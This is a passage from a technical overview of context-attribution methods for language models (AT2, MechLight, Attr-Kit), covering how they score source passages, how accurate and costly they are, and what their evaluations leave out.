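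$$F_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j=1}^{|R|}\sum_{t \in s} A^{\ell,h}_{jt}.$$

Here $A^{\ell,h}_{jt}$ is the attention to context token $t$ when the model predicts answer token $r_j$. The score of the source is a weighted sum of these features:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, F_{\ell h}(s).$$

The weights $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every answer, so AT2 has to learn them only once per model:

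1. Have the model answer 2,000 training prompts, and treat each sentence of an answer as a separate statement to attribute.
2. Toss a fair coin for every context token, hide the losing tokens from all heads, and score the original statement again. Do this 32 times per prompt.
3. Convert the resulting probabilities to logits, as ContextCite does.
4. Predict each result by adding up the scores $\tau$ of the tokens that remained.
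5. Starting from equal weights, adjust $\theta$ until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured logits, on average over the training examples.
6. For a new answer, compute $\tau$ from its attention weights, without removing anything.

Hiding a token, unlike deleting it, doesn't move the others.

Suppose a model has only two heads, and we want to attribute "Tuesday" in the library example. Head A copies facts, and head B mostly attends to the beginning of the context. Their learned weights are 2 and 0.1.

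| | Sentence 1 (Canberra) | Sentence 2 (Tuesday) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Attention of head B | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| AT2 score | 0.17 | 1.21 |

Sentence 1 scores $2 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.17$, and sentence 2 scores $2 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 1.21$. The plain average wrongly ranks sentence 1 first.

AT2 is trained to make its predictions correlate with the logits measured when sentences are removed. In the same example, the logit of "Tuesday" is 3.18 when sentence 2 is present and −1.99 when it is missing, regardless of whether sentence 1 is present. Over the four possible combinations of the two sentences, the correlation with these logits is 0.68 for the plain average's predictions and 0.99 for AT2's.

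### Accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions. They used the same two measures as the ContextCite evaluation: the log-probability drop after deleting the top five sources, and the LDS. AT2 beat both the plain average and a gradient method throughout, and the plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. ContextCite needed at least 32 runs per answer to do about as well as AT2.

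AT2 did about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task itself. It also worked for whole sentences after training on single tokens. Results were similar when AT2 attributed the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to the reasoning the model had written beforehand.

Scoring a new answer with AT2 took less than half as long as one run of the model, including the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store. Training takes 64,000 runs. If all runs took equally long, AT2's total time, including training, would drop below ContextCite's after about 2,000 answers, at 32 runs per answer for ContextCite, and below ARC-JSD's after about 670, at the 95 runs per answer ARC-JSD needs on MuSiQue.

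*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) independently tested AT2 on six Llama and Qwen3 models, using labels for the documents that support an answer. It compared AT2 with equal weights for all heads and with an average over 16 or 32 selected retrieval heads. AT2 and the selected heads both beat equal weights in almost every combination of model and task, but both had the advantage of training on the same datasets.

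All three attention methods worked well when the answer appeared word for word in a document. They did worse on yes-or-no answers and on documents that supplied an earlier step of a multi-hop question. The Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answer, and hiding that reasoning from the attention heads improved the scores. Hiding it helps find supporting documents, but it also changes the attention weights from those the model used when it wrote the answer.

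### What the weights leave out

AT2's highest-weighted head attended to clearly relevant tokens. For example, when a model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal, this head attended to the relevant parts of the match report. The head with the weight closest to zero attended to unrelated text. The large weights are concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly over all layers in Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model.

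This spread is consistent with the studies that found context-reading heads mainly in middle and later layers. A head can have a large weight because its attention helps predict removal effects, even if it doesn't carry the information itself. If two heads always attend to the same tokens and only one copies anything useful, training can't distinguish them, so their weights, which start equal, stay equal.

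*MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which traces answers to evidence in documents with text and images, compared two ways of selecting attention heads. One measured how strongly each head attended to the evidence, and the other used causal mediation analysis to estimate each head's causal effect on the output. With 90 labelled examples for choosing the heads, measuring attention took less computation, but the causal method consistently gave better attributions.

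AT2 also uses only attention from the answer to the source. In the council example, where "Tuesday" follows from two sentences together, the model might compute the day while processing the second sentence and store it there, so the answer attends only to that sentence. AT2 would then give the first sentence almost no credit, although the answer depends on it. Better weights can't fix this, because the features don't include attention between the two sentences. This may also be why the attention methods miss documents that supply earlier steps.

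Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry acknowledge that the features ignore interactions between tokens. They add that attention helps determine the whole next-token distribution, not just the token the model ends up writing. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both. In the library example with a notice that gives the date as Friday, a copying head could attend to both "Tuesday" and "Friday". AT2 would then score the notice as a source of "Tuesday", even though removing it makes "Tuesday" more likely.

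### MechLight: choosing a head by the answer it favours

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, deal with competing answers directly. In one of their examples, a model knows that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but the document places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", their method, MechLight, scores every head by how far its output favours that answer over the alternative:

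$$S^{\ell,h} = \big(u(\text{Ankara}) - u(\text{Newport})\big) \cdot a^{\ell,h},$$

where $a^{\ell,h}$ is the head's output and $u$ gives a token's vector in the unembedding matrix. It picks the head with the highest score and highlights the tokens to which that head attends. If the model answers "Newport", the two names change places in the formula. Unlike ARC-JSD's component score, $S^{\ell,h}$ has a sign and stays small when the head's output is small. But it measures only the direct effect, which later layers can cancel, and the highlights are still raw attention weights.

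MechLight was tested on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets, in cases where the source the model had used was known. The comparison methods were replacing one token at a time with padding, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one), and the attention of a single head in the last layer.

The first two result columns below show how much the top five scores reduce uncertainty about where the answer came from. The last two give the mean reciprocal rank of the answer word among the highlighted tokens, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. All figures are medians or means over models and datasets, for documents that contradict the model's memory.

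| Method | Context or memory | Which of two passages | Answer word, one passage | Answer word, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing single tokens | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | – |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | – | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| One last-layer head | about 9% | – | 0.147 | 0.162 |

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues rank MechLight first overall, but even its best result leaves three quarters of the uncertainty about the source. Replacing tokens was slightly better at telling context from memory when the two conflict, though its results varied more. MechLight also requires both competing answers in advance. Someone who knows that the document gives Ankara and the model's memory gives Newport can already tell the source from the answer, so the highlights are more useful for finding the relevant place in the text.

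All four methods got worse as the context got longer. With two long passages, MechLight and the last-layer head favoured the earlier passage, while token replacement and integrated gradients favoured the later one. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases. The models may contribute to them by using text differently depending on its position, but at least part of the bias must come from the methods, since the two kinds of method err in opposite directions on the same models.

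### Attr-Kit: reading activations instead of asking for citations

Other methods use internal activations to find the passages that support an answer. In *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) observed that answers often consist of copied phrases joined by the model's own "glue text", and used the model's hidden states to trace the copied phrases. *Attr-Kit* (Sundaresan, Gupta and Mahapatra, 2026) combines several such methods in one framework and adds a new signal, Value Flow. None of these methods needs to generate text to attribute an answer.

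Value Flow did better than the existing activation signals across several datasets and model families. On average, it was 1.4 times as accurate as citations written by the same model. With models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, these methods also came much closer to the accuracy of frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

To find out how good such methods could become, Sundaresan and colleagues searched for the subset of each signal that gave the highest accuracy. Every signal allowed nearly perfect attribution, and Value Flow needed the fewest layers to achieve it. The choice of signal may therefore matter less than knowing which parts of it to use. But this upper limit is optimistic, because a search that uses the correct labels can find a subset that fits them partly by chance, and new questions come without labels.

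Attr-Kit's task is to find passages that support the answer, so its accuracy figures concern corroborative attribution.

### What AT2 inherits from removal

AT2 learns from removals, and its main tests also measure removals, so it has the same target as ContextCite. But its features come only from the run with the full context and don't show whether the model could also produce a fact from its training. If one head copies "Canberra" from sentence 1 and "Tuesday" from sentence 2 with the same attention, AT2 gives the two sentences equal scores for their respective words. Yet only removing sentence 2 has much effect, because the model can produce "Canberra" without sentence 1.

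AT2's score for sentence 1 is too high if we judge it by the effect of removing the sentence. But if the head copied "Canberra" in the original run, the score describes that run better than the removal does, though we can't tell from attention alone whether the head copied it.

AT2 can't flag answers that depend on no source, either. Training rewards correlation within each example, and multiplying all of an example's scores by ten leaves that correlation unchanged. The scores can rank the sentences behind one answer, but nothing in training makes a score of 0.2 mean the same thing for two different answers. A fixed threshold like the one Li and colleagues suggest for ARC-JSD would have no clear meaning for AT2's scores.

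The removal tests are harder to compare when methods delete different amounts of text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines a test that keeps each token with a probability set by its attribution score. A method with higher average scores keeps more text, so the results aren't comparable until every method keeps the same expected share. Deleting the top five sentences can also remove different amounts of text, because sentences vary in length. AT2 may favour long sentences, and so delete more text, because it adds up attention over all tokens in a sentence. Reporting the number of deleted tokens next to each drop in log-probability would show whether this affects the comparison with ContextCite.
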